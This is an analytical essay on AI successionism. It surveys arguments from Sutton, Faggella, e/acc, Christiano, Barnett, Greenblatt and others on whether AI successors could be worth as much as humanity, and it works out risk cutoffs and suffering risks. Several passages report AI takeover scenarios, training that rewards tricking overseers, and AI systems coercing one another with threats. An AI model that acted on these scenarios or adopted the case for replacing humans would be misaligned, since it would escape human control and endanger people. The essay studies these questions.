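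Sutton does not seem to welcome every AI successor. He told Patel that succession could have good or bad outcomes and that change should be voluntary, which would rule out a massacre. But Truthdig's *Team Human vs. Team Posthuman* quotes him as saying that AI systems may "displace us from existence" and that people should not resist. He offered no test for telling a good successor from a bad one. Patel challenged the comparison of AI systems with offspring by pointing out that Nazis were human too, and that nobody would happily hand power to a future generation of them. When Patel later suggested giving AI systems sound values, as parents do with children, Sutton asked whether there were any universal values to give.

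### Faggella's worthy successor and effective accelerationism

Daniel Faggella, an AI market researcher, focuses mainly on the quality of the successor. He runs an interview series called *Worthy Successor*, which his podcast, The Trajectory, describes as exploring the posthuman intelligences that "deserve" to steer the future. He also held a symposium on the idea in New York in September 2025. The reporter Sigal Samuel, who heard him speak there, writes in Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) that he compared consciousness to a flame and humanity to a torch that carries it. If AI could carry the flame much further and create kinds of value that humans cannot imagine, he asked, shouldn't humans let it?

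The comparison implies that a successor must have experiences, since without them there is no flame to carry, and must be able to spread and enrich them more than humans can. An AI that felt nothing would not qualify, however intelligent it was. Faggella also thinks some forms of succession are worth preventing, which he discussed in an interview with Wright (2026).

A successor could pass both tests and still be terrible if its experiences were painful, so its experiences must also be good. One of Faggella's guests, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, gave the phrase a different meaning. According to The Trajectory, Carlsmith would like the successor to be a wiser civilization in which AI tools help people think more clearly. Humans are still present in that future, so s does not apply to it.

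Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, is a movement that advocates developing AI as fast as possible. The physicist Guillaume Verdon, who posts under the name Beff Jezos, founded it in 2022. He has written that e/acc "has no particular allegiance to the biological substrate", as Vox reports. *The Memetics of AI Successionism* (Kulveit, 2025) quotes founding notes in which Verdon argues from thermodynamics that the universe favors futures in which matter captures more free energy and turns it into entropy, and that people should help this process along.

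Even if the physics were right, it would not follow that such futures are good or that anyone should help bring them about, just as gravity does not oblige anyone to help things fall. The standard also sets almost no conditions on a successor. A lifeless paperclip factory that covered the planet would use a great deal of energy, so it might score better than a happy civilization that used little.

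Many people who adopt the e/acc label want faster technological progress but do not want humans to disappear. The investor Marc Andreessen named e/acc thinkers among his "patron saints", yet in a manifesto that Kulveit quotes, he says humans will always be the masters of technology. The British philosopher Nick Land's older accelerationism, which dates from the 1990s, is much bleaker. Science and Culture Today's *“Accelerating” Toward a Post-Human Future, and Loving It* (2026) summarizes an essay by the philosopher Vincent Lê, who writes that Land sees capitalism as a process that will end the human species and create artificial superintelligence. Lê thinks today's accelerationists have moved far from Land's original version.

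| | Main claim | Which AI successors it welcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Shiller | Replacement would be good | Only those with much better lives than humans, and only without force |
| Moravec | Replacement is inevitable, and people should embrace it | Nearly any that carry on human culture |
| Sutton | Replacement is inevitable, and people should be proud of it | Not clear: he wants voluntary change but gives no test for the successor |
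| Faggella | Replacement by a worthy successor would be good | Only those that have experiences and can greatly extend them |
| Verdon's e/acc | The universe favors more capable systems, and people should help | Nearly any, biological or not |

### The debate in 2025 and 2026

Vox calls successionism "highly influential" and reports that Faggella's symposium drew people from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, xAI and think tanks that shape US policy. One researcher at a major AI company told Samuel that he would accept human extinction because AI systems had learned from human writing, so the human spirit would live on in them. But attendance is weak evidence of belief, since Brad Carson, a former member of Congress, came to argue that AI should remain a tool, and some other attendees hoped to enhance humans or merge them with machines. Faggella told Carson that the symposium was probably the only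 room in the country where most people would disagree with him.

Nina Panickssery opposes successionism out of partiality to humans. In *Why I am not a successionist*, she worries that much of the AI safety community would prefer a sufficiently good AI successor to a human future, though this is her impression rather than a survey finding. In public, leaders of AI companies say the opposite. Sam Altman of OpenAI wrote in May 2026 that the company wanted to build tools for people and "not entities to replace them". The Nation's *The “Merge” With AI Has Already Begun* (2026) contrasts this with a 2017 blog post in which Altman wrote that humans could merge with machines or serve as a "biological bootloader" for them and fade away. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* (2026) reports a post in which Meta's chief AI officer, Alexander Wang, rejected a "handover" of society to AI.

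Samuel objects that value is always value *to* someone, and that humans are valuable to humans. Bernard Williams held a similar view. This counts against anyone who claims that AI is better from the point of view of the universe. It is a weaker objection to Shiller, because if artificial creatures could be happy, their lives would be valuable to them, and he can say this without appealing to the universe's point of view.

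Kulveit asks why successionism might spread and mostly sets aside whether it is true. Many people who build advanced AI know the arguments that it could be catastrophic, yet they want to think of themselves as good. They may also grieve at the thought of becoming obsolete, fear ending up on the wrong side of history, and trust from experience that progress improves life. Believing that replacement is noble or inevitable relieves all these tensions. Kulveit expects the pressure to adopt this belief to be strongest among people who work closest to the technology, and he thinks noticing it can give some protection.

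Kulveit's account is plausible, but he offers no data to test it. Even a correct explanation of why people hold a belief would not refute the belief. A sick person may believe in a treatment because hope is comforting, and the treatment may still work. One commenter on the post objected that Kulveit should have answered the successionists' arguments before analyzing their psychology, and that someone could write a very similar essay about why people believe in AI safety. Kulveit's explanation gives builders a reason to distrust their enthusiasm and recheck their arguments, but no reason to change s once they have done so.

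His direct arguments, in an appendix, are more relevant to the question. He says most people want their children to inherit the world, so in practice successionists could get their way only by force or trickery. Shiller and Sutton can agree with him about force, since both want replacement to be voluntary. He also warns that AI systems may become very good at persuading people of their moral worth without having any, which would make Faggella's tests hard to apply. And he notes that successionists often defend the modest claim that some future succession might be desirable, then go on as if they had shown that the likely kinds would be good.

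### What a successionist would risk

In the model, the modest claim is about the best successors, and the stronger one is about the average. If someone sets s at 1 or more for every AI that might replace humanity, extinction risk alone never gives them a reason not to use AI. Verdon's thermodynamic standard comes close to this position, as does Moravec's view that the long-run results would be the same.

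A conditional successionist also has to consider the chance that the successor is unworthy or that nothing survives at all. Suppose people could deliberately hand the world to AI. If this works, the successor is worth s_w times the human future. It fails with probability ε (epsilon) and then leaves something worth s_u times the human future, which is zero for an empty world. Handing over is better if

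(1 − ε)s_w + εs_u > 1,

so the highest acceptable risk of failure is

ε* = (s_w − 1)/(s_w − s_u).

| Value of a worthy successor (s_w) | Failure leaves an empty world | Failure leaves a world with s_u = −1 | Failure leaves a world with s_u = −10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 1.5 | 33% | 20% | 4% |
| 2 | 50% | 33% | 8% |
| 10 | 90% | 82% | 45% |

People who think a worthy successor would be exactly as good as humanity have nothing to gain from replacement, so they should accept no risk of failure to bring it about. Only people who expect the successor to be much better can justify a large risk, and even they need to be cautious if a failed attempt could produce a terrible world.

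The same is true when AI might also make living humans richer. Suppose that, in Jones's model with γ = 2, an AI that does not fail is equally likely to enrich humanity or to replace it with a worthy successor whose s is 1. These outcomes are worth about 342 and 325 units, or 333 on average, compared with 325 if society never uses the AI. The planner would accept about a 50% chance that humans die out, but at most a 2.5% chance of a failure that leaves an empty world. That limit is lower than Jones's 4.9% because half of the successes are worth no more than never using the AI.

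A conditional successionist may also have good reason to wait. Suppose a worthy successor would be worth twice as much as the human future, and a handover today would have a 50% chance of producing one and would otherwise leave an empty world. Handing over today would then have the same expected value as keeping the human future. If 20 years of research would raise the chance to 90%, waiting to hand over would be worth about one and a half times as much as handing over now, assuming a 2% discount rate and constant human welfare in the meantime.

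## Views that give an AI civilization part of the value of a human future

Most of the few people who have published a figure for an AI civilization value it at between a tenth and a third of a good human future. That makes the successor value s positive but well below 1. But they don't all compare it with the same human future, so similar percentages can imply very different limits on risk.

An estimate of s must account for whether the AI successors would be conscious, whether their lives would go well, and whether their goals would be worth achieving. The first two concern the welfare of the AI systems themselves, and the third concerns what they do with the world, including which other beings they create. An AI with no experiences could still leave a good world behind if it wanted happy creatures to exist and made them. Happy machines that wanted only paperclips would add little value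 beyond their own happiness.

### Aligned AI and good successors

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, focuses on the third question in his 2018 essay *When is unaligned AI morally valuable?* He calls an AI aligned if it tries to do what its makers want, and a good successor if people could reasonably hand the universe over to it. An unaligned AI can be a good successor if what it wants for itself is worth having.

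He makes the idea precise with a gamble. Suppose people can either hand control to a particular AI or accept a 10% chance of extinction and a 90% chance of aligned AI. The AI is a good successor if handing over control is the better choice. If extinction is valued at zero, a future under that AI must be worth at least 90% as much as a future with aligned AI. In Jones's richer model with γ = 2, a planner who expected a catastrophe to leave a successor that just met this 90% threshold would accept a 49% risk, ten times the published cutoff.

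Christiano warns against confusing an AI that deserves moral consideration with an AI whose goals are good. An AI's capacity to suffer would be a reason to treat it well, but not a reason to give it control of the future. He thinks the AI's goals matter much more for the long-run future than its own experiences. In the comments on his essay, he adds that an AI is unlikely to produce much valuable experience by accident, because nobody would be optimizing for it.

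Some people expect to be happy with whatever AI systems choose to do, as parents might be with their children. Christiano finds it equally realistic to compare AI systems with companies. On that comparison, the future might hold an automated PepsiCo maximizing some machine version of profit, rather than machine children who spread through the galaxy making strange art. He doesn't think either comparison settles the matter. He also worries that developers will optimize AI systems to seem sympathetic, so that anyone who doubted the automated PepsiCo would look like a moral monster.

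He guesses that the goals of unaligned AI would recover about 25% of the value lost by failing to align it. He is unsure of this figure and says that more thought could move it to 0% or above 90%.

AI systems might also differ widely in value around an average of 25%. Suppose one unaligned AI in four would be as good as an aligned one and the others would be worthless. If a test passed 80% of the good ones and 20% of the worthless ones, an AI that passed would have only a 57% chance of being good. To reach Christiano's 90% standard, the test could pass no more than 3% of the worthless ones. Meeting that standard would be harder if systems were built to seem sympathetic.

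Christiano treats a good successor as a "Plan B" in case alignment proves too difficult. He would choose an aligned AI even over an unaligned one that was probably good, because handing over control is irreversible, and people with an aligned AI can keep thinking and hand over control later if they still want to.

### Trading places with another civilization

Christiano's argument that some unaligned AI systems would be good successors starts from the golden rule. He would be uneasy if the people of Earth harmed the people of Alpha Centauri to benefit themselves, much as he would be if one country did this to another. If alignment is very hard, humanity may face a similar choice with AI. Humanity got here first and could refuse to share the future with anything unlike itself, but refusing might create a serious risk that nobody has a future worth having.

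Christiano develops this with a thought experiment that he calls insane. A civilization simulates a planet until evolution produces intelligent life there. Shortly before the simulated people catch up with their hosts, the hosts show them the real world and hand it over. The simulated people run on computers, so they think much faster than their hosts and are better able to keep up with any AI they build. If every civilization did this, each would give up its home and receive another from the strangers simulating it. He thinks this swap would be much better for everyone than each civilization taking a 10% risk of extinction.

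A selfish civilization could cheat by keeping its own planet and also receiving someone else's. The hosts should therefore release only civilizations that would have handed over their own world in the same position. Selfish civilizations then could not rely on receiving another planet. If only a tenth of civilizations qualified, hosts would need to run about ten simulations to find one, but the exchange could still work.

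Christiano thinks the argument could persuade even a civilization that cared only about the direct effects of its choices. Such a civilization can't be sure that it is a host. It may be inside a simulation, and being willing to hand over control would get it out.

Readers objected that a civilization willing to hand its world to anybody is a poor successor, because control would then pass to a random stranger. Hosts therefore need successors who will check their own successors, and so on. They can't do this by simulating everything exactly, because a simulated civilization has less computing power than its host, so control would pass to smaller and smaller civilizations. Hosts would instead have to predict the politics of aliens from partial evidence, which one reader thought might be about as hard as alignment. A more hopeful reply in the thread argued that anyone able to rerun evolution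 could watch the same species under thousands of different conditions, and could show it faked results for experiments that would take too much computing power to simulate.

Another reader asked whether an "unaligned" civilization with good values was really just an aligned one. This is partly a dispute about words, since Christiano calls an AI "aligned" if it is trying to do what particular people want. But the reader was right that people can only judge a successor by values they already hold. In another comment, a reader argued that human values are too complicated for a random AI to end up with, so a good successor would have to come from a process that roughly copied them, such as another run of evolution or an attempt at alignment that almost worked.

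The swap gives a fairly good reason to put s near 1 for a civilization that evolved much as humanity did. It is much less informative about the AI systems that companies build, which learn from human text and from rewards for completing tasks. Christiano acknowledges that such differences leave the situation "very confusing".

One reader thought even a universe of paperclips was not so bad, because humanity, though extinct, would have left a permanent mark. Christiano replied that this was mostly a question of quantity, and that if such a universe were halfway in value between extinction and flourishing, avoiding it would still be nearly as important as avoiding extinction. Jones's model is consistent with this, since setting s = 0.5 only doubles a small cutoff.

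### Barnett's argument that alignment may be neutral

In *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* (2024), Matthew Barnett, who writes about AI and economics, considers what alignment is worth to a total utilitarian, who wants the world to contain as much welfare as possible and doesn't care who has it. He argues that alignment changes whose preferences AI systems serve but doesn't obviously change how much satisfaction there is in total, because unaligned AI systems would satisfy their own preferences.

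Barnett argues that alignment matters to a total utilitarian only if aligned AI systems are more likely than unaligned ones to be conscious, or more inclined to create other conscious beings, and he doubts both. Unaligned AI systems might have odd goals and still enjoy achieving them. A human who longs for a luxury watch gets satisfaction from buying one, although the watch has no moral importance, and Barnett sees no reason why a conscious AI system that wants to make paperclips should be different. He also expects unaligned AI systems to be less alien than the paperclip example suggests, because they will have learned human ideas about value from human writing.

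He thinks AIs could easily match humans at creating conscious beings. Few people are total utilitarians, and birth rates are falling. Humans create many conscious animals, but mostly to eat them. Many people also prefer to leave nature alone, while an AI without that preference might build data centers on protected land and fill them with happy minds.

Population size could favor unaligned AI too. If alignment makes a small number of humans extremely rich, a utilitarian might prefer a much larger population of AI systems with less wealth each. Jones's utility function supports this. With γ = 2, unlimited wealth raises a person's yearly welfare only from 6 to 7, so a population a fifth larger at today's standard of living would produce more total welfare than making everyone infinitely rich.

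Barnett concludes that the value of alignment is unclear to a total utilitarian and plausibly about zero. In Jones's terms, s could then be close to 1, where the risk cutoff disappears. Barnett still sees reason to pursue alignment because he also cares about people alive today, who would plainly benefit from AI that shared their wish not to die. But he sees little reason to delay AI. He suggests that, for someone who cares mainly about existing people, delay is likely to be harmful if the risk of extinction is less than one in three.

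He takes that limit from Jones, whose cutoffs come near it only with log utility or if AI greatly lengthens lives.

### Would the successors be conscious?

Barnett cites octopuses as part of his case that AI systems will be conscious. Octopuses and humans last shared an ancestor, a very simple worm, more than 530 million years ago, and their nervous systems have little in common. If both are conscious, consciousness seems to have evolved more than once, which suggests that it is a fairly common product of intelligence. He also points out that leading theories define consciousness by what a mind does with information. According to global workspace theory, for example, a mind is conscious of whatever information it broadcasts widely among its specialized parts, and a computer could broadcast information this way too.

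One reader who broadly agreed with Barnett said others would disagree because many people picture intelligence as skill at reaching goals, and see joy, curiosity and consciousness as separate features that humans happen to have. On that view, engineers might build the skill without the feelings, however often evolution had combined them. Octopuses and humans also share much that a data center lacks, including bodies to protect and a need for food. Octopuses are decent evidence that consciousness doesn't require a human brain, but much weaker evidence that every kind of intelligence comes with consciousness.

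Despite progress in AI, there is still no accepted test for consciousness in a machine, and a system trained on human writing can describe feelings whether or not it has any. When organizers of a 2026 summit on existential risk asked attendees which problems deserved more resources, one attendee chose digital sentience because it seemed the most confused area.

Uncertainty about whether AIs would be conscious lowers s, but perhaps by less than one might expect. Barnett considers someone who is certain that humans are conscious but only 70% confident that unaligned AIs would be. That person can't conclude that the AI civilization is worth less, because it might also contain more minds or richer experiences. If a conscious AI civilization would have about 43% more welfare than a human future, the two futures would have equal expected welfare.

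Whether AI systems are conscious also matters less to the comparison if the human future would be full of them too. Barnett expects cost to determine whether developers build conscious workers, and cost would be about the same whether humans or AI systems were in charge. If most minds in both futures were machines of the same kind, doubt about machine consciousness would reduce the value of both and leave their ratio almost unchanged. This argument doesn't apply to Jones's model, where the comparison is with a human future without advanced AI.

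How well conscious successors would live depends largely on what their work is like. A commenter on Barnett's essay pointed out that AI systems would probably spend far more time producing than consuming. The commenter thought that pain may be too crude a motivator for a very intelligent mind, but that fear and stress might be useful enough to be common. Such lives could be worth less than human lives without being worse than nothing.

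### By-products and deliberate altruism

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, wrote the longest reply to Barnett's essay and disagrees with it about where the value of the future would come from. From a utilitarian standpoint, he expects almost all of that value to come from people deliberately trying to create it. The happiness of workers and consumers in an ordinary economy would be small by comparison, because a computer designed to create the best possible experiences could produce far more welfare than one designed to run a factory.

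Only a minority of people would need to be altruists of this kind. Suppose 10% of resources belong to people who want to create as much good as possible, and the rest to people who compete for status. The status seekers might spend their money on land on Earth or on the prettiest stars. They would have no interest in most of the universe's computing power, so the altruists could buy it cheaply.

Even without such trades, altruists can produce most of the welfare with a small share of resources. If deliberate efforts to create welfare produced 100 times as much of it from the same computer as other uses, the 10% of resources that altruists control would produce about 92% of all welfare, and a 1% share would produce about half.

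Barnett asked why humans would be more likely than unaligned AI systems to try to create good experiences. He also objected that selfish happiness counts as much as happiness created by an altruist. Greenblatt agreed that it counts, but thought there would be too little of it, since around ten billion selfish people could enjoy themselves enormously and still leave most of the universe unused. He expected humans who reflect carefully to converge on values fairly close to his own, and expected less agreement with AI systems, whose training may leave them with strange and specific goals. He also argued that two civilizations that both tried to create good experiences might disagree about which experiences are good, and each could easily value the other's efforts at a hundredth of its own. He did not think these points made a clear case against unaligned AI.

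The disagreement can be written as a formula. Let b be the share of a human-run future's value that comes from ordinary economic life, c the chance that AI successors are conscious, r the welfare of their economic life compared with that of humans if they are, and d the value they create deliberately compared with what humans would create. The successor world is then worth a fraction

f = b × c × r + (1 − b) × d

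of the human-run future, where humans also have advanced AI. The table assumes that AI economic life is as good as human economic life (r = 1) and that AI systems create a tenth as much value on purpose (d = 0.1). The percentages are the risk cutoffs that follow in Jones's model with γ = 2.

| Share of value from ordinary economic life (b) | Successors certainly conscious | Even chance that they are conscious |
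|---|---|---|
| 5% | f = 0.15, cutoff 5.7% | f = 0.12, cutoff 5.6% |
| 50% | f = 0.55, cutoff 11% | f = 0.30, cutoff 7.0% |
| 95% | f = 0.96, no cutoff | f = 0.48, cutoff 9.4% |

Whether the successors are conscious hardly matters in the top row, which fits Greenblatt's picture of the future, but it matters more than anything else in the bottom row. However, c and d are not fully independent. Another participant in the thread suspected that some humans become utilitarians because they feel pleasure and pain and have empathy for others. If so, an AI without feelings would be less likely to create happiness for others, and d would fall along with c.

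The same participant gave an argument for expecting d to be low. If there are a million possible sets of values and humans hold a thousand of them, including yours, then an AI aligned with humanity gives your values a weight of one in a thousand, while an AI that draws its values at random gives them, on average, one in a million. Barnett answered that the next generation of humans will also have new values, and that few people regard this as a catastrophe. The participant replied that future humans will share much more of their background with people today than an unaligned AI would.

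That seems right, but the size of the gap depends on how randomly an AI would acquire its values. Training on human text makes those values less random than in the example. On the other hand, only an AI that had resisted its makers would be in a position to replace them, which is some evidence that its values are bad.

Greenblatt also argued that Barnett's view does not justify complacency. If humans and unaligned AI systems would both use the universe mainly for consumption, both would waste most of its potential value. Barnett should then be enthusiastic about a third option, in which humanity willingly hands most resources to a successor designed to have good values.

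### Estimates of what an AI-run future is worth

In another exchange, Greenblatt estimated that a future run by AI systems that had seized power would have 10–30% of the value of one under human control. He expected 50–90% from a future run by aliens, and thought he would be fairly happy to hand control to dogs whose intelligence somebody had carefully raised to human level. He rated the AI future lower because the systems would have taken power after their developers tried and failed to give them values that ruled out a takeover. He imagined training that rewards systems for tricking their overseers and ruthlessly pursuing a high score, although he expected the typical case to be somewhat better.

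His opponent found it odd to trust aliens more than machines that had learned from human writing, and denied that a takeover was strong evidence of bad values. Yet after arguing at length about whether AI successors matter, the two found that their estimates differed very little. On a scale where aligned AI built tomorrow is worth 100%, the opponent put unaligned AI built tomorrow at 15%, aligned AI built in a century at 50% and unaligned AI built in a century at 25%. The opponent valued aligned AI less if it came later because they cared about people now alive and their relationships, much of which would be gone in 100 years.

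Greenblatt has also compared both futures with one run according to his own considered values. Human control would keep about two-thirds of that value and AI control about a ninth, so the AI future would be worth roughly a sixth of the human one. These estimates exclude acausal trade, in which civilizations too far apart to communicate cooperate by predicting one another's choices. He guesses that such trade might supply half the value of a future under misaligned AI.

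All these figures are guesses. Greenblatt said he had spent perhaps one day thinking about the question, and that people whose judgment he would trust had probably spent less than three years on it between them. His opponent had not thought much about the exact numbers either. Their rough agreement with Christiano's 25% is weaker evidence than independent agreement would be, because Greenblatt had read Christiano's essay and largely endorses it.

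### Disempowerment that leaves something of value

Most of these estimates concern AI takeover, which humans might survive. In *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Greenblatt guesses that a takeover would kill about half of the people then alive, on average, and would cause extinction a quarter of the time. He expects even a takeover without extinction to make the future much less good, because the AI systems would decide what to do with everything beyond Earth. He therefore thinks the value of the future depends far more on what AI systems do with the universe than on whether they spare some humans. Someone who cared mainly about people alive today would give more weight to whether humans are spared.

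Joe Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) separates the loss of control from the loss of value. He divides the argument for AI risk into six claims and assigns a probability to each. The fifth claim is that AI systems will permanently disempower nearly all of humanity, and the sixth is that this will be an existential catastrophe. Multiplying the six probabilities gave him about a 5% chance of such a catastrophe by 2070. A reader who thinks disempowerment might turn out well can lower the sixth probability and keep the other five.

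Surveys often combine extinction and disempowerment in one question. In February 2026, the organizers of the summit mentioned above asked attendees for the probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. Among the 59 who agreed to share their answers, the median was 25% and the mean 34%. Several objected to the wording. One put extinction below 10% and thought disempowerment considerably more likely, but added that disempowerment need not make the future bad or worthless. Another would not count a future in which humanity deliberately empowered a successor species that kept many human values.

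The 25% therefore can't be used directly in a model that assigns catastrophe a value of zero. If someone's 25% consists of a 10% chance of extinction and a 15% chance of disempowerment, and a disempowered future keeps half its value, the expected loss is equivalent to a 17.5% chance of extinction. The survey had no question about what a disempowered future would be worth, so its results don't provide an average estimate of s.

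The answers suggest that many attendees worry about futures in which humans stay in charge. Of the 59, 43 wanted more resources for preventing people from using AI to seize power, while opinion leaned very slightly toward spending less on misaligned AI. The question was about additional resources, so some may simply have favored neglected problems. One critic complained that the organizers had invited people with similar views and given them influential memos on human takeovers to read. The critic guessed that the group represented about 30% of thinking on AI safety.

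### Which human future is the yardstick?

The definition of s compares the successor world with a human future that has no advanced AI. Christiano and Greenblatt use a different yardstick, a future in which humans have advanced AI and keep control of it. If the successor world is worth a fraction f of *that* future, Jones's formula becomes

δ* = δ₀/(1 − f),

and s is f/(1 − δ₀). With γ = 2, successful AI makes the human future only about 5% more valuable, so the choice between these yardsticks makes little difference. The published estimates then give the following cutoffs.

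| Source | Value of an AI-run future, compared with aligned or human-controlled AI | Risk cutoff (γ = 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano | 25%, but could be 0% or above 90% | 6.5% |
| Greenblatt | 10–30% | 5.4–7.0% |
| Greenblatt's opponent | 15% | 5.8% |
| Barnett, as a total utilitarian | Plausibly about 100% | None |

Jones obtains 4.9% by valuing an AI civilization at zero. Using any of these estimates instead, except Barnett's, barely changes that figure. An economist who shares Jones's other assumptions and believes an AI civilization would be worth a quarter of a human one would get nearly the same figure by counting it as worth nothing.

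For people who expect AI to transform the future, it matters a great deal which future an AI civilization is compared with. Suppose a human future without advanced AI, confined to one planet, would be worth only a tenth of a future with aligned AI. An AI civilization worth 25% of the aligned future would then be two and a half times as good as never building AI, and no risk would be too high. Christiano's guess can thus imply s = 0.26 or s = 2.5, depending on the comparison. But never building AI is seldom the real alternative. If people could have aligned AI by waiting a few years, a takeover today would still lose three quarters of the achievable value.

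*Better Futures* (MacAskill 2025) uses a third benchmark, the best future humanity could feasibly achieve. William MacAskill is a philosopher at Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI. He thinks humanity will probably survive this century but end up with less than 10% of the value of that best future. He treats misaligned AI takeover, like extinction, as having roughly zero value. But in a part of the series written with Fin Moorhouse, he accepts that a society run by AI systems could reach a near-best future if those systems converged on the right moral view and acted on it.

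When futures are measured against the best feasible one, a value of "roughly zero" can still be significant compared with the value of human control. Suppose one AI takeover in 50 led to the best feasible future and the rest led to nothing of value. The average would be 2% of the best, which is easy to round down to zero. But if humans in control would reach only 10%, an AI takeover would be worth a fifth as much as human control, and if they would reach only 1%, as in the most extreme of MacAskill's illustrations, it would be worth twice as much.

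A lower estimate of the human future's value therefore raises s if the successor's value stays the same. *Are short AI timelines really higher leverage?*, a research note from Forethought, gives two sets of estimates of how good the human future would be without an AI takeover. The note multiplies the chances of avoiding an extreme concentration of power, avoiding other catastrophes, putting people with good enough values in charge, and avoiding mistakes in how those people reflect and combine their views. It treats the product as the share of a near-best future that humanity can expect.

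| When AI research becomes fully automated | "Mia" | "Will" |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 0.21 | 0.044 |
| 2035 | 0.27 | 0.068 |
| 2045 | 0.14 | 0.043 |

Most of the gap comes from their estimates of the chance that people with good enough values will be in charge, which for 2035 are 65% for Mia and 19.5% for Will. With automation in 2027, a takeover worth 2% of a near-best future would be worth about a tenth of Mia's human future and almost half of Will's. In Jones's model with γ = 2, the cutoffs would be 5.4% and 9.0%. The note describes its method as a back-of-the-envelope calculation and its simplifying assumptions as too strong, so the exact figures deserve little weight. But two people working on the same note differ by a factor of three to five on the value of the human future, so opinions about humans can change s as much as opinions about AI can.

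The value of the successor may not stay the same, however. Hasty development and bad values among the people in charge would make the human future worse, but they would probably also make any AI that escaped control worse, so the ratio of the two values might hardly change. If someone expects the human future to be worse than nothing, perhaps because they think factory farming will spread, the ratio no longer makes sense, and they should compare the two futures directly.

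Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, raise a deeper doubt about measuring anything by human values. They ask the reader to imagine believing that baobab trees are native to Australia and then learning that the belief came from a pill designed to produce it. The belief might still be true, but the reader would no longer have a good reason to hold it. Proponents of evolutionary debunking arguments hold that natural selection is like the pill because it gave humans values that helped their ancestors reproduce, whether or not those values were correct.

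If that is right, the belief that humans matter more than machines is among the first to doubt, since favoring one's own kind has obvious evolutionary advantages. Dale and Saad note that an argument against pro-human beliefs could leave people with no view about how humans and AI systems compare, and they stress that such arguments are extremely controversial.

Even a sound debunking argument wouldn't show that s is high. It would remove a reason for ranking humans above AI successors without giving a reason to rank them equally, and it would cast similar doubt on the human values that AI systems learn in training. It may also undermine some values less than others. Dale and Saad cite philosophers who argue that evolution undermines egoism but not impartial concern for everyone's welfare. Someone persuaded by them would rely more on total utilitarianism, but Barnett and Greenblatt disagree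 about what an AI civilization would be worth even on that view.

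## Views on which a misaligned successor is worse than an empty world

A successor world could contain enough bad things to make it worse than an empty one, in which case the successor value s is negative. People who expect this usually still want humanity to survive, but if an AI catastrophe had to happen, they would rather it left the world empty. An average estimate of s such as Christiano's 25% doesn't rule out such worlds, because good outcomes under some AI systems could offset terrible ones under others.

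Most writing on the subject concerns *suffering risks*, or s-risks. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (2016) uses the term for events that would cause suffering "in cosmically significant amounts". The center researches how to prevent such events, and it credits the concept largely to the essayist Brian Tomasik.

### Suffering as a by-product

A misaligned AI could fill the world with suffering without intending to. *Risks of Astronomical Future Suffering* (Tomasik 2011) argues that an AI capable of wiping out humanity to make paperclips would also run mines, power plants and laboratories, and would need huge numbers of intelligent robots to operate them. If those robots could feel, the AI would care about their welfare only when it affected their work.

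Simulations are another possible source of suffering. An AI that expected to meet aliens might simulate evolution on many kinds of planets to learn what the aliens would be like. If the simulations were detailed enough, the animals in them might really feel hunger, disease and attacks by predators. Preventing this suffering would take effort and make the results less accurate. Tomasik also worries about "suffering subroutines", small programs inside a larger system that learn from something resembling pain.

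Factory farming shows how large-scale suffering can arise without anyone intending cruelty. People wanted cheap meat, and the number of land animals killed for it each year rose from about 10 billion in 1970 to about 70 billion in 2020, according to DiGiovanni's *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks*.

But indifference could also produce happy by-products, as the Center on Long-Term Risk concedes. Farm animals inherited their capacity for pain from ancestors that needed it to survive, and natural selection may have made the worst pains stronger than the best pleasures. Human or AI engineers designing a digital worker would be under no such pressure. Nobody knows whether its life would be good or bad by default, so we can't tell from indifference alone whether s is above or below zero.

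### Conflict, threats and near misses

AI systems might also cause suffering on purpose. Suppose one AI cares about the welfare of other minds and a rival does not. The rival could threaten to create millions of minds in agony unless the first AI gave up territory. If the first AI refused, the rival might carry out the threat to make its next one believable. Neither AI values suffering for its own sake, and both would be better off with a deal. They might still fail to reach one, just as human states sometimes go to war when a deal would have been better for everyone.

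This route requires at least two powerful agents, one of which cares about suffering. It largely disappears if a single AI dominates the rest, as Growiec and Prettner think may happen, unless that AI later meets aliens. *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity*, a reply to an earlier article by Torres, accepts suffering risks as a serious concern but calls Torres's Hobbesian picture of a violent future in space "largely flawed".

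In a *near miss*, developers almost succeed in giving an AI good values. An AI that cares about minds but has a mistaken idea of happiness might create as many miserable minds as it can, while one that wants only paperclips has no particular interest in minds. DiGiovanni gives a harmless example from OpenAI, where researchers meant to train a language model to avoid text that people rated badly, but a bug caused the training to reward the model for producing it.

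If near misses are a serious danger, s does not rise steadily as an AI's goals get closer to human ones. A reader of Christiano's essay suggested that an almost successful attempt at alignment might produce a good successor, but such an attempt might also produce the worst one.

### AI workers with bad lives

The members of an AI civilization might have bad lives. In *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*, the philosophers Bradley and Saad (2025) imagine Emma, a computer emulation of a human brain that a company wants to make safe. The company confines her, watches her and alters her goals. These are standard ideas in AI safety, but it would be wrong to do any of them to a person without a very good reason. Since such a system would cost far more to develop than to run, the company could then sell the labor of a vast number of copies.

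Even mild misery adds up when the AI systems experiencing it are easy to copy. Suppose a successor world had ten workers for every human alive today, each with a flow utility of −1, slightly worse than not existing. In Jones's model with γ = 2 and a 2% discount rate, s would be about −1.5 and the risk cutoff would fall from 4.9% to 2.0%.

However, Bradley and Saad describe mistreatment by humans who are still in charge. A takeover might end it if the AI that took over valued the freedom of its copies. The mistreatment might also continue or get worse if that AI had no more concern for its workers than the company had.

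### Spread that prevents something better

An AI civilization with no feelings could still do harm by occupying space that something better would have used. If humanity died out and left Earth otherwise intact, another intelligent species might evolve there over the next several hundred million years, or aliens might arrive. A misaligned AI that spread through the galaxy would prevent both.

Suppose an empty galaxy had a 20% chance of eventually producing a civilization as good as the human future. If unfeeling paperclip factories filled the galaxy and prevented this, the result would be worse than an empty galaxy by 20% of the value of the human future. This argument doesn't apply if the galaxy would stay empty forever. The loss also matters only to people who hardly discount the future. At Jones's 2% rate, a civilization that arises even 1,000 years from now has almost no value today.

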